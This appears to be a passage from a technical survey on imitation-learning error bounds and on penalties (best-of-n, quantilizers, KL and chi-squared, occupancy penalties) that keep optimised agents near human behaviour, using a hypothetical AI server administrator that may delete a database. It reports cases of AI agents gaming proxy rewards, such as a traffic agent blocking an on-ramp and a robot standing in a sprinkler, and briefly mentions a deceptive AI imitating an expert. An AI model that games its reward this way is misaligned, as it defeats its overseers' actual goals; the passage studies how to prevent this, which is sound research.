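The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound shows how badly a policy with a given error rate can do, but learning from data need not produce such a policy. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that behavioural cloning would learn Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example perfectly from a single recorded episode. They therefore looked for tasks that are hard for every method.

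"Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning" shows that, in general, the learner's reward shortfall must grow quadratically with the episode length $T$. Suppose there are $|S|$ states, $n$ recorded episodes, and a demonstrator whose rule may change from one time step to the next. For every learning method, there is a task on which its expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at least a constant times $|S|T^2/n$, or a constant times $T$ if that is smaller. This holds even if the learner can act in the environment for $n$ episodes and ask the demonstrator what to do at every step. Cloning achieves this rate, so DAgger cannot beat it in the worst case. DAgger's linear bound is consistent with this, because it assumes that mistakes are recoverable.

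The difficulty comes from states that are missing from the data. A state with probability $p$ at a given step is absent from all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^n$, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the total probability of unseen states. This contribution is never more than about $0.37/n$, which is tiny, but there may be many such states. Suppose each step has a thousand unusual states, each with a probability of one in 100,000. After 100,000 recordings, an operator would still have about a 0.37% chance of being in an unseen state at any given step. Over 100 steps, this could affect up to 37% of sessions.

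An accurate simulator helps reduce the imitator's shortfall. Rajaraman and colleagues' method copies the demonstrator in every recorded state and uses known transition probabilities to choose actions elsewhere. If the demonstrator always makes the same choice in a given state, the method's shortfall grows with $T^{1.5}$ instead of $T^2$.

Matching states as well as actions can also make losses grow more slowly with episode length. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a task called Cliff, in which one wrong action leaves the agent at the bottom of a cliff for the rest of the episode. Suppose the average error per step is again $10^{-4}$, over an episode of 100 steps. Cloning measures only errors in the choice of action along the demonstrator's route. The episode's total error, 100 times $10^{-4}$, could therefore all fall on the first step,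 and the agent would go over the cliff in 1% of episodes. A method that matches states also counts each later step at the bottom as an error. A fall on the first step then counts as an error on all 100 steps, so such falls can happen in only about 0.01% of episodes.

In general, the bound on extra cost falls from order $T^2\varepsilon$ to order $T\varepsilon$. But for the server administrator, 0.01% is still a hundred times the human deletion rate. The improvement disappears if the deletion comes on the last step of a session, because the mismatch then lasts only one step.

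Asking the demonstrator also does not reduce the harm from an unrecoverable mistake. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in tasks where such mistakes are possible, choosing wrongly with probability $\kappa$ in a single state can worsen performance by an amount on the order of $\kappa T^2$. To reduce this to $\kappa T$, the error rate in that state must fall by a factor of $T$. They add that matching states has a better bound but requires a harder search. With ten possible commands at each of 100 steps, a learner that matches states may have to consider $10^{100}$ sequences, whereas cloning involves only 1,000 state-command pairs.

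### Copying accidents in the recordings

Matching the recorded states too closely can also cause mistakes. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the demonstrator always takes the same action, which leads to either of two states with equal probability. By chance, a small set of recordings will usually contain one state more often than the other. An imitator that tries to match the recorded frequencies may then take a different action to reach that state more often. Cloning avoids this mistake because it copies the demonstrator's action without trying to match how often each state occurs.

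In the worst case, the shortfall from this kind of matching is proportional to $T/\sqrt n$, while cloning's is proportional to $T^2/n$. For 100-step episodes, ignoring constants and the number of states, matching has the better guarantee until there are 10,000 recordings, after which cloning does. The paper's remedy, *replay estimation*, runs a cloned policy many times in a simulator. It estimates how often the demonstrator visits each state more accurately by using these runs where the clone is reliable and the original recordings elsewhere. The shortfall is then proportional to the smaller of $T^{1.5}/n$ and $T/\sqrt n$.

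Chance has a similar effect on rare harms. If operators delete the database once in a million sessions, about one in ten sets of 100,000 recordings will contain a deletion. An imitator that exactly matched a set with one deletion would delete the database once in every 100,000 sessions, ten times the operators' true rate. An imitator that exactly matched any of the other nine sets would never delete it.

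### When the length of the episode stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound under some conditions. It studies cloning with log loss, the usual loss for training language models. For each recorded step, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gives to the operator's command. The sum over an episode is the negative log-probability of all the operator's choices in that episode. The servers' randomness contributes the same amount under every policy, so minimising the loss also finds the policy under which the whole recorded episodes are most probable.

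Standard results about such estimates then limit the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions of whole episodes, written $h^2$ here. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h^2\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $4Rh^2$, where $R$ is the most reward an episode can give. If an episode earns one point for success and nothing otherwise, $R=1$ and the bound doesn't depend on the episode's length $T$. If each step can earn a point, $R=T$ and the bound is linear in $T$.

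Like the side-by-side comparison, the proof uses the fact that the imitator and the demonstrator are in the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. If that chance is low on the demonstrator's episodes, it is equally low on the imitator's, with no extra factor of $T$.

This result depends on three assumptions. First, $\Pi$ must include the demonstrator's actual policy. Second, the size of $\Pi$ must not grow with episode length, which usually means using the same network at every step. If training can learn a separate rule for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the quadratic bound of Rajaraman and colleagues applies again. Third, the demonstrator must be consistent. When demonstrators vary their choices, as human operators do, the shortfall generally shrinks as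 $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. If rewards also add up over steps, the number of recordings needed can again grow with $T^2$.

Foster and colleagues prove that asking the demonstrator questions gives no general advantage in this setting. Even with two candidate policies and recoverable mistakes, on some tasks every method falls short by at least a constant times $T/n$. Asking can still help when the demonstrator's behaviour is hard to learn but its consequences are easy to correct. In one of their constructions, an imitator that can ask questions learns to fix a bad first step, while one that has only recordings must learn the complicated first step itself.

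Their experiments mostly fit the theory. In a walking simulation and the Atari game *BeamRider*, they varied the length of episodes from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to make them comparable. The gap between imitator and demonstrator hardly changed with length in the simulation and shrank slightly in *BeamRider*. When a small language model had to complete sequences of brackets, the gap grew with length, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex network. The demonstrators in all these tests were trained networks, and the imitators had the same architecture. $\Pi$ was therefore certain to contain the demonstrator's policy, which developers can't assume when the demonstrator is a person.

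### From Hellinger distance to a deletion rate

Because $h^2$ compares whole episodes, it also limits the probability of any event in them. Sorting episodes into those with the event and those without cannot increase the Hellinger distance, so

$$\sqrt{P_\pi(E)}\;\le\;\sqrt{P_H(E)}+h.$$

Squaring both sides, and using the fact that $2ab\le a^2+b^2$, gives

$$P_\pi(E)\;\le\;P_H(E)+2h\sqrt{P_H(E)}+h^2\;\le\;2P_H(E)+2h^2.$$

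Foster and colleagues use a similar inequality with $h^2$ in place of $2h^2$, but a coefficient of 1 is too small for their definition of the distance. If an event's probability rises from 1% to 4%, $h^2$ can be as low as 0.0102, and their version would then limit the new probability to at most 3.02%.

The term $2P_H(E)$ is a multiplicative bound with a factor of two, and $2h^2$ is an additive error that stays the same however rare the harm is. If the human rate of a harm is one in a million, the multiplicative term matters only when $h^2$ is about that small. Guaranteeing at most ten deletions per million sessions requires $h^2$ to be no more than $4\times10^{-6}$. The table combines this requirement with the bound on $h^2$, allowing a 1% chance that the guarantee fails ($\delta=0.01$).

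| Policies that training can choose from | Most deletions allowed after 100,000 recordings | Recordings needed to guarantee ten in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidate policies | 0.021% of sessions | 2.6 million |
| Every fixed rule for 1,000 states and 100 commands | 18% of sessions | 2.3 billion |
| A network with one million 16-bit parameters | No useful limit | 5.5 trillion |

A company that records 10,000 sessions a day would need about nine months to collect enough data for the two candidates and over 600 years for the 1,000-state table. Networks often learn from far less data than their number of parameters suggests, so the figure in the last row is the amount required for this theorem's guarantee, not a forecast of what a network would need.

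The difficulty is largely real with just two candidates, though. Suppose they are identical except that the first deletes the database in one session per million, as the operators do, and the second does so in 20 sessions per million. If 100,000 recordings include one deletion, which happens about 10% of the time, the second candidate makes the data more probable, so training chooses it. More recordings would be needed to correct the mistake, because better training on the same ones would still choose the second candidate.

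### When no available policy is right

If operators act on memories that the state description leaves out, training may not be able to choose their true policy. In that case, even the best available imitator will have some error, no matter how many sessions the company records.

How this error grows with episode length depends on how we measure it. Foster and colleagues note that if the best available policy chooses a wrong action with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step, cloning with a loss that counts wrong actions can lose on the order of $RT\varepsilon$. With log loss, the factor of $T$ disappears if some available policy is close to the demonstrator's in chi-squared divergence over whole episodes, but this is a much stronger requirement than choosing the right action in most states.

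*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines the same problem for models that predict a sequence one item at a time. It suggests that, in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can probably do substantially better than an error factor proportional to the sequence's length. If that factor is 100 for a sequence of 100 steps, the trained model could have an error of one in 10,000 even when the best available model has an error of one in a million. The paper leaves open whether learners that can question the demonstrator could avoid this, and whether the simplest definition of such a mismatch is meaningful for training language models.

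Continuous actions, such as steering angles or forces on a robot's joints, can make an imitator's errors grow exponentially. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that this can happen even in systems where the effects of a small disturbance die out exponentially fast. A smooth imitator that always takes the same action in the same state can make errors exponentially larger than its error on the training data, even though the demonstrator is equally smooth and consistent. For example, an error that grew by 10% per step would be almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

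This applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrator's data, but the imitator may avoid the problem if its actions change abruptly between nearby states, depend on earlier states, or are much more random in some states than in others. The problem may also disappear if the demonstrations are spread out enough. Simchowitz and colleagues present this as a reason robots benefit from policies that commit to several actions at once or sample their actions from a flexible distribution.

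The result doesn't contradict the length-independent bound of Foster and colleagues. Two consistent drivers whose steering angles always differ slightly never choose exactly the same action, so the Hellinger distance between their episodes is as large as possible, even if their cars stay close together. With continuous actions such as steering angles, a small average error is therefore not evidence that $h^2$ is small. A server administrator that types discrete commands avoids this particular problem.

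### Why average reward does not settle the deletion rate

Many of these theorems hold for every reward function within a stated range, so we can set the reward to 1 if the database survives a session and 0 if it does not. The shortfall in expected reward is then the increase in the probability of a deletion. Foster and colleagues' bound limits this increase to $4h^2$ when the demonstrators are consistent. When the demonstrators vary, the bound has one term that shrinks as the harm becomes rarer and another, roughly proportional to $h^2$, that does not. Cohen and colleagues bound the probability of unlikely events directly, but their result is for an imitator that can hand control back to the demonstrator when it is unsure.

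Measured average reward is much weaker evidence because it covers only one reward function. In one of Foster and colleagues' training runs on the walking task, an estimated Hellinger distance followed average reward closely. This makes the estimated distance a useful guide to ordinary performance, but not to rare accidents.

A high average can even hide an increase in accidents. Suppose operators average 100 points per session, and a deletion reduces a session's score to zero. An imitator that deletes the database in 0.1% of sessions and earns 100.2 points in the rest would average about 100.1, outscoring the operators while deleting the database a thousand times as often.

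## Adding a reward to human-like behaviour

An exact imitator scores no better than the operators. To score higher, a system has to produce some sessions more often than the operators do, and rare harms may become more likely along with the useful sessions. How much the risk of harm rises depends on how the system uses the reward. Suppose for now that the developers know the operators' distribution exactly, so none of the extra risk comes from imperfect copying.

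### Keeping the best of several draws

The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*: draw $n$ sessions from the operators' distribution, score each with the proxy, and carry out the one with the highest score. The chosen session can contain a deletion only if at least one of the draws does. The chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance for a single draw, so for any event $E$,

$$P_{\text{best of }n}(E)\;\le\;n\,P_H(E).$$

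A quantilizer that keeps the top $1/n$ of sessions has the same bound as best-of-$n$ but behaves slightly differently. Best-of-10 picks a session from below the quantilizer's cutoff whenever all ten draws fall below it, which the quantilizer never does. With the invented figures used earlier for the quantilizer, best-of-10 does a large clear-out in 33.5% of sessions, compared with 40% for the quantilizer, and its average proxy return is 90.2 rather than 96.0. Both delete the database in ten sessions per million.

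Drawing ten responses from a language model and keeping one is easy, but the server administrator would have to rehearse ten sessions on disposable copies and hope that the real servers respond the same way. Picking the best of ten commands at every step would avoid the rehearsals, but the factors of ten would then multiply over the session, as they do for a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time.

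Increasing $n$ raises the average proxy return and loosens the bound. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far an inaccurate proxy can then overrate the selected sessions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's typical (root-mean-square) error over the base distribution. Best-of-$n$ makes no session more than $n$ times as likely, so the mean squared error over the selected sessions is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the proxy overrates the sessions selected by best-of-100 by at most 0.1 on average. For best-of-10,000, the limit is 1, the full range of the reward.

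Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at about this rate on some tasks. In a test on school mathematics problems, a language model's accuracy first rose with $n$ and then fell, while the reward model still gave the selected answers high scores. Huang and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell where accuracy starts to fall, especially since that point can differ between prompts.

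### Penalising the KL divergence

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself instead of selecting among draws, so it needs some other way of staying close to human behaviour. The usual one is a penalty. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses. They then train the language model to maximise

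$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,H),$$

where $H$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The same formula would apply to an administrator that starts from the operators' distribution of sessions.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Let $Z$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under $H$, and define

$$\pi^*(e)=\frac{H(e)\,e^{r(e)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

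Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. If the rewards span a range of $R$, then $Z$ is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, and so

$$\frac{\pi^*(e)}{H(e)}\;\le\;e^{R/\beta}.$$

The optimum therefore has a multiplicative bound, but the factor can be enormous. For a reward range of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,026. Halving the weight squares the factor to about 485 million.

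If we divide the proxy returns in the server example by 400, a session with a deletion scores 1 and a large clear-out scores 0.375. Halving the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 then raises the share of sessions in which the optimal policy deletes the database from 0.43% to 85%.

The bound applies only to the exact optimum. If training stops short of it, we know only the policy's KL divergence, and a divergence of 1 allows a deletion in about 9.5% of sessions, or 95,000 times the human rate. A fixed KL budget has the same weakness, since the factor by which it lets a harm exceed the human rate grows without limit as the harm becomes rarer. Some developers in effect use such a budget by adjusting $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target.

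### Rewards with heavy tails

The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is also useless if the reward has no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, writing the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. Their result depends on how quickly very large rewards become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, such as $e^{-t}$ or $e^{-t/100}$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

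Their construction takes a threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. Each of those outcomes is worth at least $t$, so together they add about $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P_H(r>t)}.$$

Suppose the probability of exceeding $t$ under the base policy is $1/t^3$, and we want to add 10 to the average reward. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy has to exceed it 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15. With a threshold of a million, it has to do so only once in 100,000 episodes, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The second policy makes an outcome with a base probability of $10^{-18}$ ten trillion times as likely. If the tail were $e^{-t}$ instead, the logarithm of this probability ratio would grow in proportion to $t$, and the divergence would stay close to 10 however high the threshold was.

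The true value need not improve. A policy with almost no divergence from the base policy behaves like it in nearly every episode, so if the true value is light-tailed, its average barely changes even as the proxy reward becomes very large. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. By contrast, if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

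They find the same split when an agent keeps only outcomes whose proxy reward is above some threshold. A quantilizer does this, with a threshold that rises as $q$ shrinks. Under conditions slightly stronger than a heavy-tailed error, the average true value of the kept outcomes returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds at each $q$, but the benefit of selection disappears.

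Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words), and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing that would make the construction work. If the chatbot produced the best text the search found 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be 13.35, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light tails alone are not enough. Earlier work found that optimising against small reward models lowers true performance, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that are not independent of quality.

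A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but setting bounds can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are clipped to a fixed interval, which would leave it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Even with a bounded reward, an outcome that is both very rare and very highly scored is dangerous under a KL penalty. The server proxy is already bounded, and the KL-penalised administrator still deleted the database in 85% of sessions at the lower weight.

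### Replacing KL with chi-squared

A chi-squared penalty reduces this danger because it penalises large density ratios more heavily than a KL penalty does. At the optimum, making a session slightly more likely must increase the penalty by as much as it increases the reward. That increase in the penalty grows with the logarithm of the session's density ratio under KL, but with the ratio itself under chi-squared. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and two sessions whose rewards differ by 0.1, the KL optimum makes the better session's ratio $e$ (about 2.7) times the other's. The chi-squared optimum makes it larger by only one, as long as neither ratio is zero.

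The ratios cannot all be above one, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The largest ratio under the chi-squared optimum is therefore at most $1+R/\beta$, which is 11 for a range $R$ of 1 and a weight $\beta$ of 0.1. This bound assumes the penalty uses half the chi-squared divergence defined earlier, a common convention.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of each response's density ratio. The paper's version adds the ratio itself to the logarithm, which applies both penalties at once and still limits the optimal policy's density ratio to about $1+R/\beta$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also prove that the trained model does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, meaning one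 whose average density ratio is small. Guarantees for ordinary DPO generally need the data to cover every policy that training could choose.

Chi-squared divergence from the base policy controls how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If the root-mean-square error under the base policy is $\varepsilon$, the average error under policy $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the full chi-squared divergence. The corresponding bound for best-of-n is $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, which uses the largest density ratio, $n$, instead of the average density ratio under $\pi$, $1+\chi^2$.

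Huang and colleagues (2025) obtain a chi-squared optimum without further training. Their sampler draws responses from the base model and uses their scores to estimate a cut-off. It then draws again and accepts each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. The penalty weight fixes the target distribution, and extra draws only bring the output closer to it. Under best-of-n, by contrast, extra draws allow the output to depart further from the base model.

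The table compares the methods in the server example, with each one tuned to the same average proxy return of 90.2, the average for best-of-10.

| Method | Setting | Deletions per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Keeps the top 11.9% | 8.4 |
| Best-of-n | 10 draws | 10 |
| Chi-squared penalty | Weight 0.031 | 28 |
| KL penalty | Weight 0.095 | 6,410 |

The KL penalty does so badly here because a deletion scores 400 before rescaling, while the next best session scores 150. If a deletion scored only 150, the KL optimum would make deletions and large clear-outs more likely by the same factor, about nine. The choice of method therefore matters more if some rare harm has an exceptionally high score, and the designers can't check this for a harm they haven't thought of.

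### Does a quantilizer gain anything over its base model?

Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing a model of human behaviour adds little safety at a given level of ability. The natural way to build a quantilizer is to train a generative model on what people do, draw from it about $1/q$ times and keep the best draw. A system that draws once is about as safe as a person and no more capable. Drawing more times makes it more capable by producing less typical behaviour, which weakens the safety guarantee. A thousand draws might yield the plan of an unusually gifted biologist, or the plan of a deceptive AI imitating one if the generative model ever produces such plans.

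The method also takes a lot of computing power. Keeping the top thousandth takes about a thousand draws and is equivalent to halving the options ten times. Jermyn suspects that developers would get more from using the same computing power for a larger model or longer training.

One reply to the essay is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on a generative model, when the human distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. They were never meant to be safer than the generative model itself. The table supports this reply. Plain imitation is the safest policy in it, but the KL-penalised policy causes about 760 times as many deletions as the quantilizer with the same proxy return. Jermyn's comparison with the base model and the reply's comparison with other optimisers are both correct, and developers who have already decided to beat the human average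 need the second one.

According to the same reply, the trade-off between filtering and safety is a minor issue compared with the possibility that the training distribution is already unsafe. The reply also suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that users wouldn't need a thousand draws each time.

If costs are never negative, Taylor's bound requires only a finite average cost under human behaviour, however large a single loss may be. Another commenter says that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn agrees that useful limits are doubtful, but this is too pessimistic for such costs. Carey's results show that the problem comes from hidden benefits with no upper limit.

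A third suggestion is to improve the model gradually by repeatedly training it on its own best outputs, so that its typical work gets better. Jermyn thinks this seems better than asking directly for superhuman work, but takes little comfort in it, since a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. The quantilizer's limit on harm also weakens over repeated rounds. If each round keeps the top half of the previous round's outputs, no single round more than doubles the probability of a harm, but ten rounds can make it 1,024 times as likely as under the original human distribution.

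### Penalising where the agent spends its time

All of these calculations treat a session or a response as one choice. An administrator that chooses command by command needs a penalty it can apply at each step, and RLHF's usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any common divergence, however it is scaled, there is a task on which some policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward.

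In their construction, the agent starts in a good state that it can leave but never return to. The base policy leaves with a probability of 1% at each step, and the other policy leaves with a probability of 2%. The two policies' action probabilities differ by only one percentage point, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time spent in the good state is a third lower under the second policy.

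They therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits, and let $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ be their standard deviations there. For any policy that visits only pairs the base policy can visit,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(H,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(H,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_H)}\right).$$

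The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to $\pi$ can change the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and the chi-squared divergence. The remainder can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from $\rho$ times a gain in true reward.

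Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy return rises by one standard deviation and the divergence is 1. The misleading part can account for at most $\sqrt{0.36\times1}=0.6$ of that rise, so the true reward must rise by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. This lower limit can't be any higher at a divergence of 1, because the same inequality limits the proxy gain to the square root of the divergence. If the agent needed a divergence of 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower limit would be −0.25, so the true reward could fall.

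The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will improve on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task on which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no policy makes the lower limit positive. On such a task, an agent that maximises the limit is safe on average but may gain nothing.

### Traffic, insulin and three other tests

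Laidlaw and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). Like generative adversarial imitation learning, ORPO trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's. It uses the classifier's output to estimate a density ratio for each pair, then subtracts a multiple of that ratio from the proxy reward.

They compared penalties on five tasks:

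- In the traffic simulator, where average speed stands in for short commutes, an agent without a penalty parked a car on the on-ramp so that motorway traffic could flow freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy for choosing lockdown levels left out political costs.
- In blood glucose control, the true reward measured a simulated patient's health, while the proxy put more weight on the price of insulin.
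- For a language model, the proxy was a small reward model and a much larger one stood in for the truth.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

The table shows the true reward for the best version of each kind of penalty. Higher numbers are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
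|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Glucose control shows most clearly why occupancy matters. An agent with an action penalty can save money by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy would each time. Every dose looks normal, but the shortfall accumulates and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Even with the best weight, the action penalty left the patient no better off than the base policy did. The occupancy penalty responds to the unusual glucose levels and achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

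In the traffic environment, the action penalty worked almost as well as the occupancy penalty. Chi-squared penalties usually worked at least as well as KL penalties, but the best result in the pandemic environment came from a KL penalty on state occupancy.

Reinforcement learning on the proxy without a penalty cut the language model's true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL or chi-squared penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81 and 16.94 respectively. The penalties differed more in reliability. Laidlaw and colleagues trained five models with each penalty and had another language model compare their responses with the original model's. The chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL models won up to 54%, but one won only 12% because it had learned to exploit the proxy. Action and occupancy penalties are equivalent here because the model gives one response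 per prompt. They would differ for a language model administering a server, because its commands would alter the states it encounters later.

Choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which developers don't normally have, and the wrong weight could give much worse results. In traffic, the chi-squared occupancy penalty scored −1.15 at its best weight and −54.35 at a quarter of it. Most of the base policies also weren't based on real human behaviour. The glucose policy imitated a standard automatic controller, and the traffic policy imitated a mathematical model of human drivers. The pandemic policy was a partial exception, since its examples included strategies that governments used against COVID-19.

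### Why a higher average can hide more deletions

The theorem limits the fall in average true reward but does not limit each harm separately. Suppose again that the correlation is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, and the proxy return rises by 0.9 standard deviations. The theorem then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations. The proxy gain requires a divergence of at least 0.81, which leaves up to 0.19 for other changes.

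Operators delete the database once in 100 million steps. Ignoring discounting, a divergence of 0.19 is enough to make deletions 4,400 times as frequent, at about one in 23,000 steps or 0.44% of sessions. Even if each deletion lowers the true reward by 100 of its per-step standard deviations, these deletions lower the average by only 0.004 standard deviations. The guarantee still holds because the gain elsewhere is much larger than this loss.

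A sufficiently harmful deletion does affect the theorem's guarantee, by changing the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose a deletion lowers the true reward by 2 million standard deviations of ordinary reward. Although deletions are rare, they then account for nearly all the variance in the true reward, and its standard deviation becomes 200 times as large. Unless the proxy also penalises deletions, its correlation with the true reward falls from 0.8 to 0.004 or less, and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. But the designers would most likely see no deletions in 100,000 recorded sessions, so they would measure a correlation of about 0.8 and set a penalty that is too weak.

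The practical algorithm weakens the protection further. Laidlaw and colleagues limit how much the classifier can change the reward for any one pair, to keep training stable. They also discard the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate the divergence. Both steps are sensible for improving average performance, but they reduce the influence of very large density ratios, the ones that matter for a rare harm.

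A maximum-ratio penalty like Kosoy's would charge for the deletion directly, at the price of needing the operators' true rate in every state.

### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty can also fail to single out good behaviour at all. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained three agents in each of four small grid worlds: a safe agent that stopped learning early, a cheating agent trained on the flawed proxy, and a good agent trained on the true reward. They then penalised agents for their distance from the safe agent and checked whether any penalty weight would rank the good agent above the other two.

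Let $J_G$, $J_C$ and $J_S$ be the proxy returns of the good, cheating and safe agents, and let $D_G$ and $D_C$ be the good and cheating agents' divergences from the safe one. The good agent beats the safe agent only if the weight $\lambda$ is below $(J_G-J_S)/D_G$. If the cheating agent is further from the safe agent than the good agent is, the good agent beats the cheating agent only if $\lambda$ is above $(J_C-J_G)/(D_C-D_G)$. Suppose the good agent gains 4 points over the safe agent at a divergence of 2, and the cheating agent gains 10 points at a divergence of 3. The weight would have to be both below 2 and above 6, so no weight works. If the cheating agent's divergence were 8, any weight between 1 and 2 would work.

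The table shows how many of ten training runs had a workable weight. Each agent has two versions that choose actions randomly in different ways. The "soft" version favours actions with higher estimated value, and the "mostly greedy" version takes the best action except for a random one 5% of the time.

| Agents and penalty | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
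| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a workable weight. In rocks and diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear to be worth ten diamonds each, no weight worked under any version.

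This limitation doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows for tasks where the lower limit can't rise above zero. Opryshko and colleagues also only ranked three finished agents and didn't train any with the penalty. A penalised agent might have found a fourth policy that was better than the safe one and still honest.

Laidlaw and colleagues got a different result, and their choice of reference policy probably explains much of the difference. Their own tomato-watering robot improved from 5.86 to 9.17 with an occupancy penalty. Their reference policy was a well-trained robot that took a random action 10% of the time, so good behaviour was already common and the agent only had to remove the mistakes. Opryshko and colleagues used a reference policy that had stopped learning early, and the good agent had to move a long way from it. Human operators could resemble either reference policy. Their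 best sessions may be common enough for a penalty to favour them, but the chi-squared penalty would be infinite for anything no operator has tried, whether it is a much better way of running servers or a new way of destroying them.

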